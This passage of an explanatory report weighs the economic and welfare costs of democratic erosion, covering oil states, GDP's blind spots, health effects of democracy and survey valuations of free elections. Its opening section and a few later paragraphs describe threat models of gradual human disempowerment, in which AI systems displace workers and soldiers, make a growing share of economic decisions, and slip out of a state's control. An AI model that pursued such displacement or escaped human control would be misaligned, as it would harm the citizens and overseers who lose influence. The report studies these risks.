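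If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the taxable income and staffed the security forces, governments would need their citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments replace people one task at a time because AI is cheaper or faster, and those that refuse fall behind, so no AI system has to seize power. Elections might continue while the government had less and less reason to act on the results.

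The argument assumes that AI keeps improving and spreading. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) includes the criticism that such scenarios take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. Workers may also resist while they still have bargaining power. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* cites American dockworkers who struck over automation and won protection against fully automated equipment, and Hollywood screenwriters who won limits on AI after nearly five months on strike.

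### Democracy's advantages over dictatorship

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) makes a related argument about competition between kinds of government. He reviews explanations of why democracies spread and survived, and asks whether each would still hold after large-scale automation. He describes democracy as having had an "evolutionary advantage" because states that gave people political rights gained something that dictatorships found hard to match.

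| Source of the advantage | How it favoured democracy | How automation might weaken it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated workers | Industry needed skilled people, which gave them bargaining power | AI does skilled work | Talented people are still scarce in AI development |
| Mass armies | Rulers gave the vote to people they asked to fight | Drones and autonomous weapons replace soldiers | Governments may still need taxpayers to fund wars |
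| Innovation | Open societies may invent more | AI does research under any government | Studies disagree on whether democracies invent more |
| Information | Rulers of centralized states struggled to process what they needed to know | AI can process it centrally | Central control also concentrates mistakes |
| Falling inequality | The rich had less to fear from voters | Profits go to the owners of AI | Evidence on AI and inequality is mixed |

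The military explanation fits the timing of reform, since European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. But there have been few such cases, and several changes usually happened at once. Von Knebel doubts that elites gave up power mainly because they feared revolt, whereas a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson makes that fear central. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, AI surveillance that suppresses protest, as in the Chinese study of facial recognition, could undermine democracy even in a country that still needed its workers.

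AI might also protect democracy by making countries richer, because wealthy democracies are less likely to start declining. But Von Knebel notes that wealth does not seem to stop the decline once it has begun.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, examine the information advantage more formally. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners fail because useful knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. In their model, a company has a head office and two local managers, and the question is who should own the branches. Two numbers decide it. The first, *λ*, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when the head office directs all the branches together. The second, *α*, is the fraction of that effort's value that the manager could realize without the head office. Central ownership is sure to be more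 efficient if

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

If a manager could realize a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60 percent. In the model, local ownership is better when managers hold knowledge they can't pass on, however large the benefits of coordination. AI changes this by turning that knowledge into records the head office can copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power and weaken the incentive to invest in people's skills. Their model describes companies, but by analogy it suggests that a dictatorship with good AI might run its economy better than the Soviet Union did.

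### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their income from payments for a resource such as oil, rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Their rulers can fund the army and reward allies without taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. Such countries tend to do worse than their wealth would suggest, a pattern known as the resource curse.

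AI could put other governments in a similar position. According to Dorrell, taxes on employment supplied just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in the UK. If machines replaced most workers, governments would have to tax the owners of the machines instead. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistributing the proceeds wouldn't fully solve the political problem. People living on government payments would depend on a government that no longer depended on their work.

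*Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the tokens, or small units of text, that AI systems process, also makes the comparison with oil. It claims that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for those two countries. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which earned similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when a revolt seems a real danger. So a government that doesn't need its people's work may still look after them because it fears revolt, but that reason would also weaken if AI protected the government against revolt.

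Norway, the main counterexample, was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it has remained one. Established democracies might manage income from AI in the same way. But Norway still needs its people to staff its schools, hospitals and companies, and to run the oil industry. An economy that AI could run almost alone would be a harder test, which no country has yet faced.

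### Would the economy collapse as well?

If removing people from power also wrecked the economy, the damage would at least show up in GDP. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic path where this happens. AI concentrates wealth, democratic institutions break, people's skills collapse, and the expected surge in growth never arrives.

The collapse in skills could begin with students' choices. Carvalho imagines an AI program that improves from beating half the participants in a coding competition to beating 85 percent. Students who hear about this have less reason to learn to code. When fewer students learn, the same program can beat 95 percent of the next group without improving. Companies then rely on it more, and still fewer students learn. Other effects could speed this up. Learning one skill makes others easier, so people who stop doing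 mathematics may become worse at other kinds of reasoning. Young people also learn from classmates, colleagues and neighbours, and a neighbourhood where few adults work has fewer people to learn from. As precedents, Carvalho cites the decline of literacy in Europe after the fall of the Western Roman Empire and the damage colonial rule did to indigenous societies.

In Carvalho's account, concentrated power removes the people who would have stopped this spiral, though it doesn't start it. Employers used to need healthy and educated workers, which gave them some reason to support public schools and hospitals. Owners of capable AI systems and robots would have little reason to do so, and might even gain from the collapse.

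It isn't clear that output would fall. A collapse in human skills would reduce output only if production still depended on those skills. AI would have to be good enough to discourage people from learning them but not good enough to do the work that requires them. This could happen in a profession where AI does the routine work and experienced people catch its mistakes, once those people retire. If AI could also do the checking, output might keep rising.

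Carvalho describes another way GDP could shrink, largely because of how it is counted. A family that owns a car factory could switch it to making robots, then use the robots to grow food and keep house. GDP mainly counts goods and services that people sell, so it would miss much of this production and could fall even if the family lived better than before. Carvalho concludes that GDP "would become meaningless as a measure of economic activity". Such a drop would be a poor measure of the harm to everyone else.

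This scenario doesn't depend entirely on a few companies controlling AI. Carvalho expects that if anyone could run advanced systems cheaply, economic power would be less concentrated, but employers would still need fewer people and students would still have less reason to learn. He presents the scenario as a tail risk, a severe outcome with a low probability, so an assessor has reason to consider a very large loss but not to treat one as typical.

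### When GDP rises while democracy weakens

The part of the loss that comes through schooling should shrink as people do less of the work. By a standard approximation, if every worker becomes 5 percent less productive, output falls by 5 percent multiplied by labour's share of income. That share has been about 60 percent in the United States for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so output would fall by 3 percent. If automation cut the share to 20 percent, the same damage to people's skills would reduce output by only 1 percent. If losses rose to those levels over twenty years, the expected loss in the worked example would be $4.3 billion in the first case and $1.4 billion in the second, though neither figure measures how much freedom people had lost.

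Other parts of the loss might grow. An automated economy relies more on expensive equipment, so investors might react more strongly to a government that ignores the courts or seizes property. It is uncertain whether labour's share of income will fall, and how quickly. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that current models differ widely on which jobs and industries are most vulnerable to AI.

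GDP can also mislead if AI speeds up growth while damaging institutions. Suppose AI raises the trillion-dollar country's annual growth from 2 percent to 3 percent, but also contributes to a breakdown that leaves output 5 percent lower after twenty years.

| After 20 years | Output |
|---|---|
| No AI, democracy survives | $1,486 billion |
| AI, democracy survives | $1,806 billion |
| AI, democracy breaks down | $1,716 billion |

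The country's GDP is 15 percent, or $230 billion a year, higher than it would be without AI. The loss due to the breakdown is the $90 billion difference between the last two rows. To find it, an assessor has to know how the same country would have fared with the same technology and intact institutions, and there is no such comparison in any country's history yet. In the growth scenarios of 20 to 30 percent a year that Dorrell discusses, the loss would be almost impossible to see, because an economy growing at 25 percent would make up a 5 percent loss in less than three months.

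Existing economic models already distinguish growth from who benefits from it. In the benchmark scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which covers the European Union, automation raises output by 12 percent and shifts income from labour to capital, which governments tax more lightly. Automating more public services then puts more strain on government budgets in the EU as a whole and in all but two member states. If foreign investors own the new machines, much of the income leaves the country, but GDP still includes it because the production happened there.

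Wages may not give a better warning. Assuming competitive markets, estimates in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) for twelve industrialized economies imply that labour's share of income is above the level at which wages are highest, so a technology that reduced the share would raise pay. The paper still warns that workers who own little capital could face political dangers, possibly including less stable democratic governments.

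Kulveit and colleagues describe a long-run scenario in which humans become wealthier in absolute terms while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Eventually, much of GDP could consist of activity that serves AI operations, such as building more computing infrastructure. Consumer spending now makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, so rising output usually means that people are buying more of what they want, but that connection would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

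### Losses that nobody can reverse

Past dictatorships have often ended. At the average rate of democratization in the 2019 study, 1.84 percent a year, about 69 percent of new dictatorships would survive for twenty years and 40 percent for fifty. Including this chance of recovery in the worked example cuts the permanent loss from $1,277 billion to about $667 billion, and the expected loss from $25.5 billion to $13.3 billion. If AI made recovery impossible, it would roughly double the loss from each breakdown, even without making breakdowns more likely.

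Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible, because a government that didn't need workers or soldiers would have little to fear from strikes, protests or mutiny. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people by threatening them, but they can't frighten an autonomous AI system into obedience, and they would also face growing numbers of unemployed and resentful citizens. This is a reason not to assume that every democratic breakdown is permanent, though a state that lost control of its AI systems would not necessarily become a democracy.

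The discount rate matters much more when the loss is permanent. The table shows the loss given breakdown for a loss that rises to 5 percent and stays there.

| Discount rate | Loss ends after 20 years | Loss never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $459 billion | $4,557 billion |
| 3 percent | $354 billion | $1,277 billion |
| 5 percent | $277 billion | $654 billion |

The twenty-year loss changes by a factor of 1.7 between the lowest and highest discount rates, and the permanent loss by a factor of seven. But at 3 percent, losses after year 100 add only $87 billion, about 7 percent of the total. Under the formula, a dictatorship that lasts a century is therefore almost as bad as one that never ends, which many people would dispute.

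If the economy grows at least as fast as the discount rate, each year's share of a permanent percentage loss in output is worth at least as much today as the previous year's, and the total is infinite. This would happen with 20 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate. Economists usually avoid it by choosing a higher discount rate when they expect rapid growth, since an extra dollar matters less to people who are much richer. The estimated size of a permanent loss in a fast-growing AI economy therefore depends mostly on the choice of discount rate, which evidence about democracy cannot settle.

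If every country lost democracy, the harm would also be harder to measure, because no democracies would remain for comparison. More fundamentally, making the loss permanent only multiplies the yearly effect on output, so it adds nothing to the estimate if that effect is zero. If a dictatorship raised output by 5 percent, making it permanent would increase the apparent benefit from $354 billion to $1,277 billion.

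## What output leaves out, and welfare measures that add it back

People who find it absurd to count a dictatorship's harm as zero because output held up probably value democracy for more than the income it brings. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen gives three reasons to value it. Democracy has instrumental value when it leads to something else people want, such as higher incomes or fewer early deaths. It has intrinsic value because voting, speaking openly and being able to remove a government are themselves part of a good life. It also has a constructive role, since people often work out what they need by arguing about it in public.

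Sen illustrates the intrinsic value of freedom with an imaginary dictator who takes over a market economy and orders everyone to produce and consume exactly what they would have chosen anyway. Everyone ends up with the same goods but loses the freedom to choose them, and an assessor who looked only at the goods would find no harm.

Supporters of democracy often argue from results alone. V-Dem's *The Case for Democracy* (2021) bases its argument on growth, economic stability and help for the poor. It cites Brazil, where making voting easier for people with little schooling cut invalid votes by 10 percent and raised public health spending by 34 percent over the next eight years. But an argument based only on such results fails wherever an autocracy grows as fast or spends as much on public health.

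### What the national accounts record

In 2008, French president Nicolas Sarkozy asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress. In its 2009 report, the commission accepted GDP as a measure of market production but objected to using it as a measure of well-being. Several of its objections matter for democratic erosion.

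GDP per head is an average, so it doesn't show how income is distributed. Suppose ten people earn 10,000 dollars each. One of them, a politician's friend, then gains control of the local market. The friend's income rises to 28,000 dollars and everyone else's falls to 8,000. The average is still 10,000, but the median, the income of the person in the middle, has dropped to 8,000. Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi recommend giving the median more prominence. An average also wouldn't show the rising share of income going to top earners in backsliding American states.

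Early death barely affects GDP if the people who die have already retired. It can even raise GDP per head. In a town of 1,000 people with an average income of 2,000 dollars, the deaths of 20 people who earned 500 dollars each would raise the average to about 2,031 dollars.

GDP also leaves out the value of leisure. A government that outlaws unions may lengthen the working week, which raises output but leaves people less time with their families.

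National accountants value most public services at what they cost, because nobody sells them. A government that spends $1 billion on informants therefore adds as much to GDP as one that spends it on nurses. If it raises the money through a tax that cuts spending on restaurant meals by the same amount, GDP stays level, even though people have lost the meals and are now spied on. Economists call spending that only prevents or offsets a harm "defensive", and Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi give prisons as an example. Surveillance of political opponents is worse, because it does harm, but national accountants count it the same way as police work that solves burglaries.

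Elections add to GDP only through their costs, such as printing ballots and paying polling staff, and the right to vote itself adds nothing. Romania's rerun of its annulled election therefore added a second set of costs to GDP.

Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi treat "political voice" as a dimension of quality of life, alongside others such as health and education. They value it for both of Sen's reasons, that speaking up and dissenting without fear are essential freedoms and that they help correct bad policies. They wanted statisticians to measure political voice partly by asking citizens, because most existing indicators relied on experts.

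### When institutions change and income does not

Statisticians in nearly every country compile GDP every year under common international rules, so an assessor can compare Poland with Peru, or Peru with itself ten years earlier. GDP weights goods and services by their market prices, so no official has to decide how much a haircut should count relative to a bicycle. People in richer countries also tend to live longer and get more schooling. An assessor could reasonably argue that GDP is a good enough stand-in for the things it leaves out, because they rise and fall with it.

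The evidence for that argument comes mainly from comparisons between rich and poor countries. Denmark, for example, is richer than Malawi, and its people live longer. But to assess democratic erosion, we need to know whether lives in one country can get worse when its institutions weaken, even if its income doesn't fall.

In *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019) tested these relationships in 170 countries. They measured a country's "democratic experience" by adding up its yearly democracy scores since 1900, with older years counting slightly less. Each yearly score is the product of V-Dem's five components of electoral democracy. They then compared changes between 1995 and 2015.

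| Change from 1995 to 2015 | Correlation with the change in democratic experience |
|---|---|
| GDP per head | −0.10, which chance could easily produce |
| Government health spending | +0.40 |
| Death rate from heart and circulatory disease | −0.39 |

Countries that gained democratic experience spent more on health and had fewer deaths from heart disease, but their incomes did not grow noticeably faster. An assessor who relied on GDP would have missed the improvement in health.

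These are simple correlations, so they don't refute the studies that find an effect on income after allowing for each country's past income. They are also modest, since a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation. Among high-income countries, even the link with health spending was too weak to detect, so the test provides little evidence about rich democracies.

Changes in GDP can also be a poor measure of harm. Templin, Dieleman and colleagues found in 2021 that democracies are more likely than autocracies to maintain health coverage during a recession, so the same fall in output may do more harm in an autocracy.

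### Consumption-equivalent welfare

Jones and Klenow's *Beyond GDP?* (2016) combines consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality into a broader measure of welfare than GDP.

Jones and Klenow compare welfare across countries by considering a person who is about to be born in the United States without knowing as whom. The person could be rich or poor, and could die at 2 or at 92. Jones and Klenow calculate the fraction *λ* to which everyone's consumption in the United States would have to shrink, in every year of life, for this person to be equally happy to be born at random in France. If *λ* is 0.9, welfare in France is 90 percent of the American level. A simple version of the calculation has four steps.

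1. Value one year of one person's life as *ū* + log *C* + *v*(*l*). Here *C* is the person's consumption, *l* is their leisure and *v*(*l*) is how much they value it. The constant *ū* sets how much it is worth to be alive at all. The logarithm means that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.
2. Average this over everyone in the country. Inequality lowers the average, because taking 1,000 dollars from a poor person does more harm than giving it to a rich person does good. If the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the average is *f* = *ū* + log *c* + *v*(*l*) − ½*σ*², where *c* is average consumption.
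3. Multiply *f* by life expectancy, *e*, to get the value of a whole life.
4. Find the *λ* that makes the two lives equally good.

With 0 for the country used as the yardstick and 1 for the country being compared with it, the answer is

log *λ* = [(*e*₁ − *e*₀) / *e*₀] × *f*₁ + log(*c*₁ / *c*₀) + [*v*(*l*₁) − *v*(*l*₀)] − ½(*σ*₁² − *σ*₀²)

The four parts are the contributions of life expectancy, consumption, leisure and inequality. In the life-expectancy part, *f*₁ converts extra years of life into consumption. Its size can be roughly estimated from the value of a statistical life. If that value is 10 million dollars, it equals about 180 years of average American consumption. A middle-aged person has around 40 years left, so each year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption. In a country that consumes a tenth as much per person, the logarithm lowers this to about 2.2 years.

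In 2005, French GDP per head was 67.2 percent of the American level. For France, Jones and Klenow used household surveys, which also let them include inequality in leisure.

| Adjustment for France | Effect on welfare relative to income (log points) |
|---|---|
| Longer lives | +15.5 |
| Smaller share of output consumed | −15.2 |
| More leisure | +8.3 |
| Consumption more equal | +10.2 |
| Leisure more equal | +12.4 |
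| Total | +31.2 |

Applying the total to 67.2 gives 91.8, so by this measure France was only about 8 percent behind the United States. Jones and Klenow report that their measure is highly correlated with GDP per head across countries, but that the two often differ widely for individual countries.

The formula has no term for political freedom. In 2002, China's GDP per head was 10.1 percent of the American level, and its welfare by this measure was 6.3 percent. Shorter lives and low consumption as a share of output account for nearly all of the difference between the two figures. If China had introduced free elections and nothing else had changed, its welfare would still have been measured at 6.3 percent.

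Two other features weaken the measure as a guide to democratic erosion. Jones and Klenow count government consumption as part of *c*, so informants' wages still add to measured welfare. They also define leisure as time not spent working. Read literally, the formula counts extra leisure as a gain to set against lost income when a journalist loses her job for criticizing the government. The same would hold for a prisoner who does no work.

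Jones and Klenow's *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* (2016) describes a limitation of their index, which uses data from a single year and assumes that death rates and leisure at each age will stay the same. In the year after a government takes over the courts, people may work, consume and die at about the same rates as before, and the index would then show no loss even if their health later became far worse.

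### Does democracy lengthen lives?

There is more evidence for democracy's effect on life expectancy than on any other part of the formula, though researchers disagree about it. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Health Outcomes* (2025) reviews the dispute. In 2006 the political scientist Michael Ross found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child deaths, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide progress. He credited income growth and cheap medical technology instead.

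Masayuki Kudamatsu's 2012 study of sub-Saharan Africa compared babies born to the same mother before and after democratization. Infant mortality fell by about 12 percent. It did not fall in countries where dictators held fraudulent elections or where the leader changed without democratization. This method removes lasting differences between families, which makes it stronger evidence than comparisons between countries, but it can't rule out the effects of everything else that changed at the time, such as foreign aid.

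Timing may explain part of the disagreement. In a study of infant deaths from 1800 to 2015, Susumu Annaka and Masaaki Higashijima found that about two thirds of the benefit of political liberalization arrives within 30 years, so a study covering two decades would miss much of it. The kind of transition may matter too. Earlier research cited in *Democracy Matters for Child Health* (2025) found that child mortality fell after transitions led by protest rather than violence. Democratization does not always improve health, according to *When do democratic transitions reduce or increase child mortality?* (2022), since some new democracies are neither accountable nor competent.

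Most of this research concerns children. Bollyky and colleagues looked at adults, using 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000 and stayed democratic. They compared each with a weighted mix of 55 lasting autocracies that had similar incomes, schooling, child mortality and urban populations. They estimated life expectancy as if the HIV epidemic had not occurred, because donors gave heavily to both kinds of government to fight it. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15 was 3 percent higher in the new democracies. The gain was already 0.3 percent in the first year, which is rather early for new clinics and tobacco taxes to have had an effect, so other changes at the time may explain part of it.

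The deaths most closely tied to democracy came from heart disease and road accidents. Preventing them takes lasting health services and law enforcement, and foreign donors rarely pay for either. Within countries, democratic experience accounted for 22 percent of the variation in heart disease deaths, and GDP accounted for 12 percent. Democratic experience accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in HIV deaths, which donors do pay to prevent.

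Bollyky and colleagues also removed the components of their democracy measure one at a time. The link with these deaths lost statistical significance only when they removed free and fair elections. This result is not clear-cut, because they used a strict 1 percent cutoff, and without elections the link with heart disease still came close to passing the usual 5 percent one. But it agrees with the studies of income, in which the collapse of elections was also the only change that consistently did damage.

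### Ten months of life

Evidence on gains in democracy may not apply to losses. Wigley, Dieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Autocratisation and universal health coverage*, studied 17 countries whose score on V-Dem's electoral index started falling between 2000 and 2010 and dropped by at least 0.1. They estimated what would have happened without the decline by extracting shared patterns from 119 countries that had no such decline, much as the study of democratic breakdown did.

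Over the next ten years, life expectancy at age five in the 17 countries rose from 64.7 to 66.1 years. Without the democratic decline, it would have risen to an estimated 66.9. The loss of about ten months would have been hard to notice because life expectancy was still rising. Access to effective health care also improved more slowly, and people paid more out of pocket for care. All 17 countries had low or middle incomes, and six were already autocracies when the decline began.

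Jones and Klenow's formula can include the loss of life directly. Life expectancy falls by 0.8 years out of 66.9, or 1.2 percent. If people consume a tenth as much as Americans, a year of life is worth 2.2 years of consumption, so the loss equals 2.6 percent of consumption. In the trillion-dollar country of the worked estimate, where consumption including public services is 800 billion dollars a year, that is about 21 billion dollars a year. The average loss of output after a democratic breakdown, 1.5 percent, is 15 billion dollars a year. The loss from shorter lives could therefore be larger than the loss of output, although the formula assumes that the higher death rates last for people's whole lives.

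An assessor could also count deaths and multiply them by the value of a statistical life. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that one extra point of democratic experience cuts deaths from heart disease by about 2 percent over 20 years. In an earlier example, halving a country's clean-elections score lowered the product of V-Dem's five components from 0.512 to 0.256. After four years at the lower score, the country would have lost about one point. If 100,000 of its people die of heart disease each year, and losing a point does as much harm as gaining one does good, there would eventually be about 2,000 extra deaths a year. Those deaths would be valued at $3.2 billion using $1.6 million per life, or $20 billion using $10 million.

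Adding the two calculations together would count heart disease twice. Similarly, if total GDP falls because some workers have died, adding that fall to the value of their lives would count their lost consumption twice, because the value of their lives already includes it. An assessor should therefore combine deaths with output per head.

Death figures are also least reliable in the countries where they matter most. Both health studies use modelled estimates for countries with poor records, and some governments may hide deaths. *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* (2022) compared official Covid-19 deaths with excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) and found tentative evidence that at least some autocracies under-reported deaths. If regimes start to hide deaths as they become less democratic, estimates will understate the harm.

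### Famine

Sen argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Governments that face elections have a strong reason to prevent starvation, and newspapers report where it is beginning. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed at least two million people under British rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence. China's famine of 1958–61 killed close to 30 million people, by the estimate Sen uses. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, and the central government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

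Sen also showed that famines can happen without a collapse in output. During the Bangladesh famine of 1974, more food was available per person than in the years just before and after. People starved because they lost their work and couldn't afford to eat. So even a measure of food production, let alone GDP, might not have shown the danger.

Critics dispute how much elections protect people from famine. The famine researcher Alex de Waal points to Sudan, where perhaps 250,000 people died in 1988 under an elected government, most of them southerners caught in a civil war. Others cite the deaths from hunger in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders can reply that these were weak democracies, or that too few people died to count as a substantial famine. Both replies are partly convincing, but each exclusion makes Sen's claim harder to test. It is also hard to separate the effect of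 democracy from that of wealth, because rich countries don't have famines under any government.

Sen did not think that democracy prevents ordinary deprivation. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's normal death rate, which was higher than China's, caused more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had. Voters and journalists respond far more readily to a sudden disaster than to children who die a few at a time from bad water. That is a reason to estimate famine separately from the everyday health effects of losing democracy, as a tail risk. Jones and Klenow's index would measure a famine badly because it would treat one year's death rates as permanent.

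### How much of the harm comes back

The table applies the formula to an invented country where democracy breaks down. It combines the average loss of output, assuming consumption falls in proportion, with the ten months of life lost and a small assumed rise in inequality.

| Change after the breakdown | Effect on welfare (percent of consumption) |
|---|---|
| Consumption per head falls 1.5 percent | −1.5 |
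| Life expectancy falls from 66.9 to 66.1 years | −2.6 |
| *σ*, the spread of consumption, rises from 0.50 to 0.51 | −0.5 |
| Working hours stay the same | 0 |
| Free elections end | 0 |
| Total | −4.6 |

The measured harm is three times the loss of output. It would be larger if the breakdown raised inequality or deaths further. It could also be much smaller, because Ross's results would put the health effect close to zero. Nobody can say what share of the whole harm 4.6 percent represents, because the formula doesn't include a value for the elections.

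The omission matters most in countries where people have good health care but no real choice of government. Bollyky and colleagues note that Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each raised life expectancy by at least ten years between 1996 and 2016, with a great deal of foreign aid, while remaining among the least democratic countries in the world. When critics objected that Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, had been re-elected with 98.7 percent of the vote in 2017, a former health minister replied that people should judge a democracy by how educated, healthy and secure its citizens are, not by its elections. Anyone who uses consumption-equivalent welfare to measure the whole harm has to accept the minister's view that elections should not count.

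An economist could add political freedom to the formula as one more term:

*φ* × (*F*₁ − *F*₀)

Here *F* is a country's score on an index such as V-Dem's, and *φ* is the weight people give to it. If *φ* were 0.5, a fall of 0.2 in the score would be equivalent to losing 10 percent of consumption, more than twice everything else in the table. If *φ* were 0.05, the same fall would be equivalent to losing 1 percent. We can't estimate *φ* from data on incomes and deaths because it depends on how much consumption people would give up to keep their freedom.

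## Valuing democracy directly: choices, life satisfaction and separate scales

Economists have two main ways to estimate *φ*, the missing weight on political freedom. They can ask people to choose between imaginary societies, or compare how satisfied people are with their lives under different institutions. Assessors who distrust both methods can still judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost without putting a monetary value on freedom.

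### Choosing between imaginary societies

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, showed pairs of imaginary societies to about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. The societies varied at random in six features: whether they had free elections, public health care, inequality, average income, whether effort or connections helped people get ahead, and the respondent's own income. Respondents chose one society from each of seven pairs and rated both from 0 to 10.

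Random assignment shows how much each feature adds to a society's appeal when the others stay the same. The price of free elections is their effect divided by the effect of extra income. In a later study of eight countries, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, found that free elections made Americans 26.2 percentage points more likely to choose a society. Extra income equal to the national average, about 6,000 dollars a month, made them 21.0 points more likely. So the price was

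26.2 / 21.0 = 1.25

or 125 percent of average income. The average American would have needed about 7,500 dollars more a month to find a society without free elections equally attractive.

In the 2023 study, which used the ratings, the price was 168 percent of average income in Brazil, 219 percent in the United States and 236 percent in France. A Brazilian on an average income would have needed 2.7 times that income, and an American or French person more than three times theirs. The 2026 study covered only city dwellers in China and India and found much wider differences.

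| Country | Effect of free elections (points) | Effect of extra income equal to the average (points) | Price of free elections (percent of average income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 48.0 | 24.5 | 196 |
| United States | 26.2 | 21.0 | 125 |
| Mexico | 28.8 | 27.6 | 104 |
| South Africa | 23.5 | 24.5 | 96 |
| Philippines | 18.5 | 23.8 | 78 |
| India | 9.9 | 17.2 | 58 |
| Singapore | 14.6 | 33.6 | 43 |
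| China | 8.9 | 33.9 | 26 |

Even the lowest price, in China, is higher than the 20 percent that democracy adds to income in the best-known estimate. The American price is about 80 times the average loss of 1.5 percent after a democratic breakdown.

These prices also give a rough value for *φ*. An American on an average income would need 2.25 times that income to make up for losing free elections. In the welfare formula, that loss would be as bad as losing 56 percent of consumption. For China the equivalent loss is 21 percent. If the end of free elections lowered a country's V-Dem score by 0.4, *φ* would be about 2 in the United States (the logarithm of 2.25, which is 0.81, divided by 0.4) and 0.6 in China.

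### Why the price is so uncertain

The price depends on how strongly people react to income, which the 2023 study tested only over a narrow range. Respondents compared societies in which their own income would be 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, so the widest gap between two societies was 45 percent of average income. The American price of 219 percent, which would roughly triple a person's income, is an extrapolation to a gap almost five times as wide.

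The result for French health care is a reason for caution. By the same method, French respondents valued a public health system at 200 percent of average income, although France spends about 12 percent of its GDP on health. People can value a service at far more than it costs, but a gap this large suggests that respondents largely ignored small differences in income, which would inflate the estimated value of everything else.

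The 2026 study offered respondents hypothetical incomes from about 0.3 to 2.8 times the average. Income above twice the average added almost nothing to a society's appeal, so a single price for democracy in each country is misleading. People with above-average hypothetical incomes wanted two to four times as much compensation for losing elections as people with below-average ones. There may be no sum that would compensate some respondents.

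Answers also changed during the survey. Americans' choices in the first pair put the price of elections at 216 percent of average income, compared with 125 percent over all eight pairs. In the Philippines it was 302 percent in the first pair and 78 percent overall. The first-pair figures are imprecise, but the drop appears in all eight countries, mainly because respondents reacted more to income in later pairs. They may have become better at weighing the features or started to skim for the largest number.

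Respondents also valued safety highly. For Americans, moving from a society where people are frequently afraid to walk alone at night to one where they rarely are was worth about 130 percent of average income, slightly more than free elections. In Singapore, the figures were about 138 percent for safety and 43 percent for elections. If a government used AI surveillance to make the streets safe and then abolished elections, these valuations imply that the average American would be no worse off and the average Singaporean would be better off. Some readers will take that as a finding about what people want, and others as proof that the method cannot value a right.

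*Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* (Chu, Williamson and Yeung, 2025) found a similar pattern in six countries, including Egypt, Italy and Japan. Most people would not give up free elections for wealth, but they generally preferred a very safe country without elections to a very dangerous one with them. They gave up civil liberties and checks on the government more readily than elections. *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?* (2025), another experiment, found that economic well-being affects how strongly Americans prefer principles such as the rule of law and free expression. How much people would give up for elections is therefore a poor guide to how much they value courts or a free press, which backsliding governments often attack first.

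The two groups of researchers disagree about how much countries differ. Chu and colleagues found little variation between countries and see this as evidence against the idea that Asian societies hold distinct political values. In the 2026 study, Adserà and colleagues estimate that country accounts for more than half of the explained variation in people's attachment to elections. Only India and the United States appear in both studies, so the choice of countries may explain part of the disagreement.

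### Voters who forgive their own side

If Americans would need twice their income to accept the end of free elections, we might expect them to reject politicians who undermine democracy. Graham and Svolik (2020) tested this in *Democracy in America?* by asking 1,691 American voters to make about 21,600 choices in total between imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in party, policies, profession and other features. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that support the other party or ignoring rulings by judges appointed by the other party.

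An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 percent. In contests with the combinations of party and policy that voters usually see, the loss was only 3.5 points. When voters' own party put up the undemocratic candidate, support fell from 63.1 to 54.8 percent, so only about 13 percent of those who would have backed their party's candidate stopped doing so. Voters punished candidates more for having extramarital affairs or underpaying their taxes than for taking undemocratic positions.

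A real election in Montana in 2017 produced a similar result. The day before the vote, the Republican candidate for Congress, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Voters punished him by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts, and he won.

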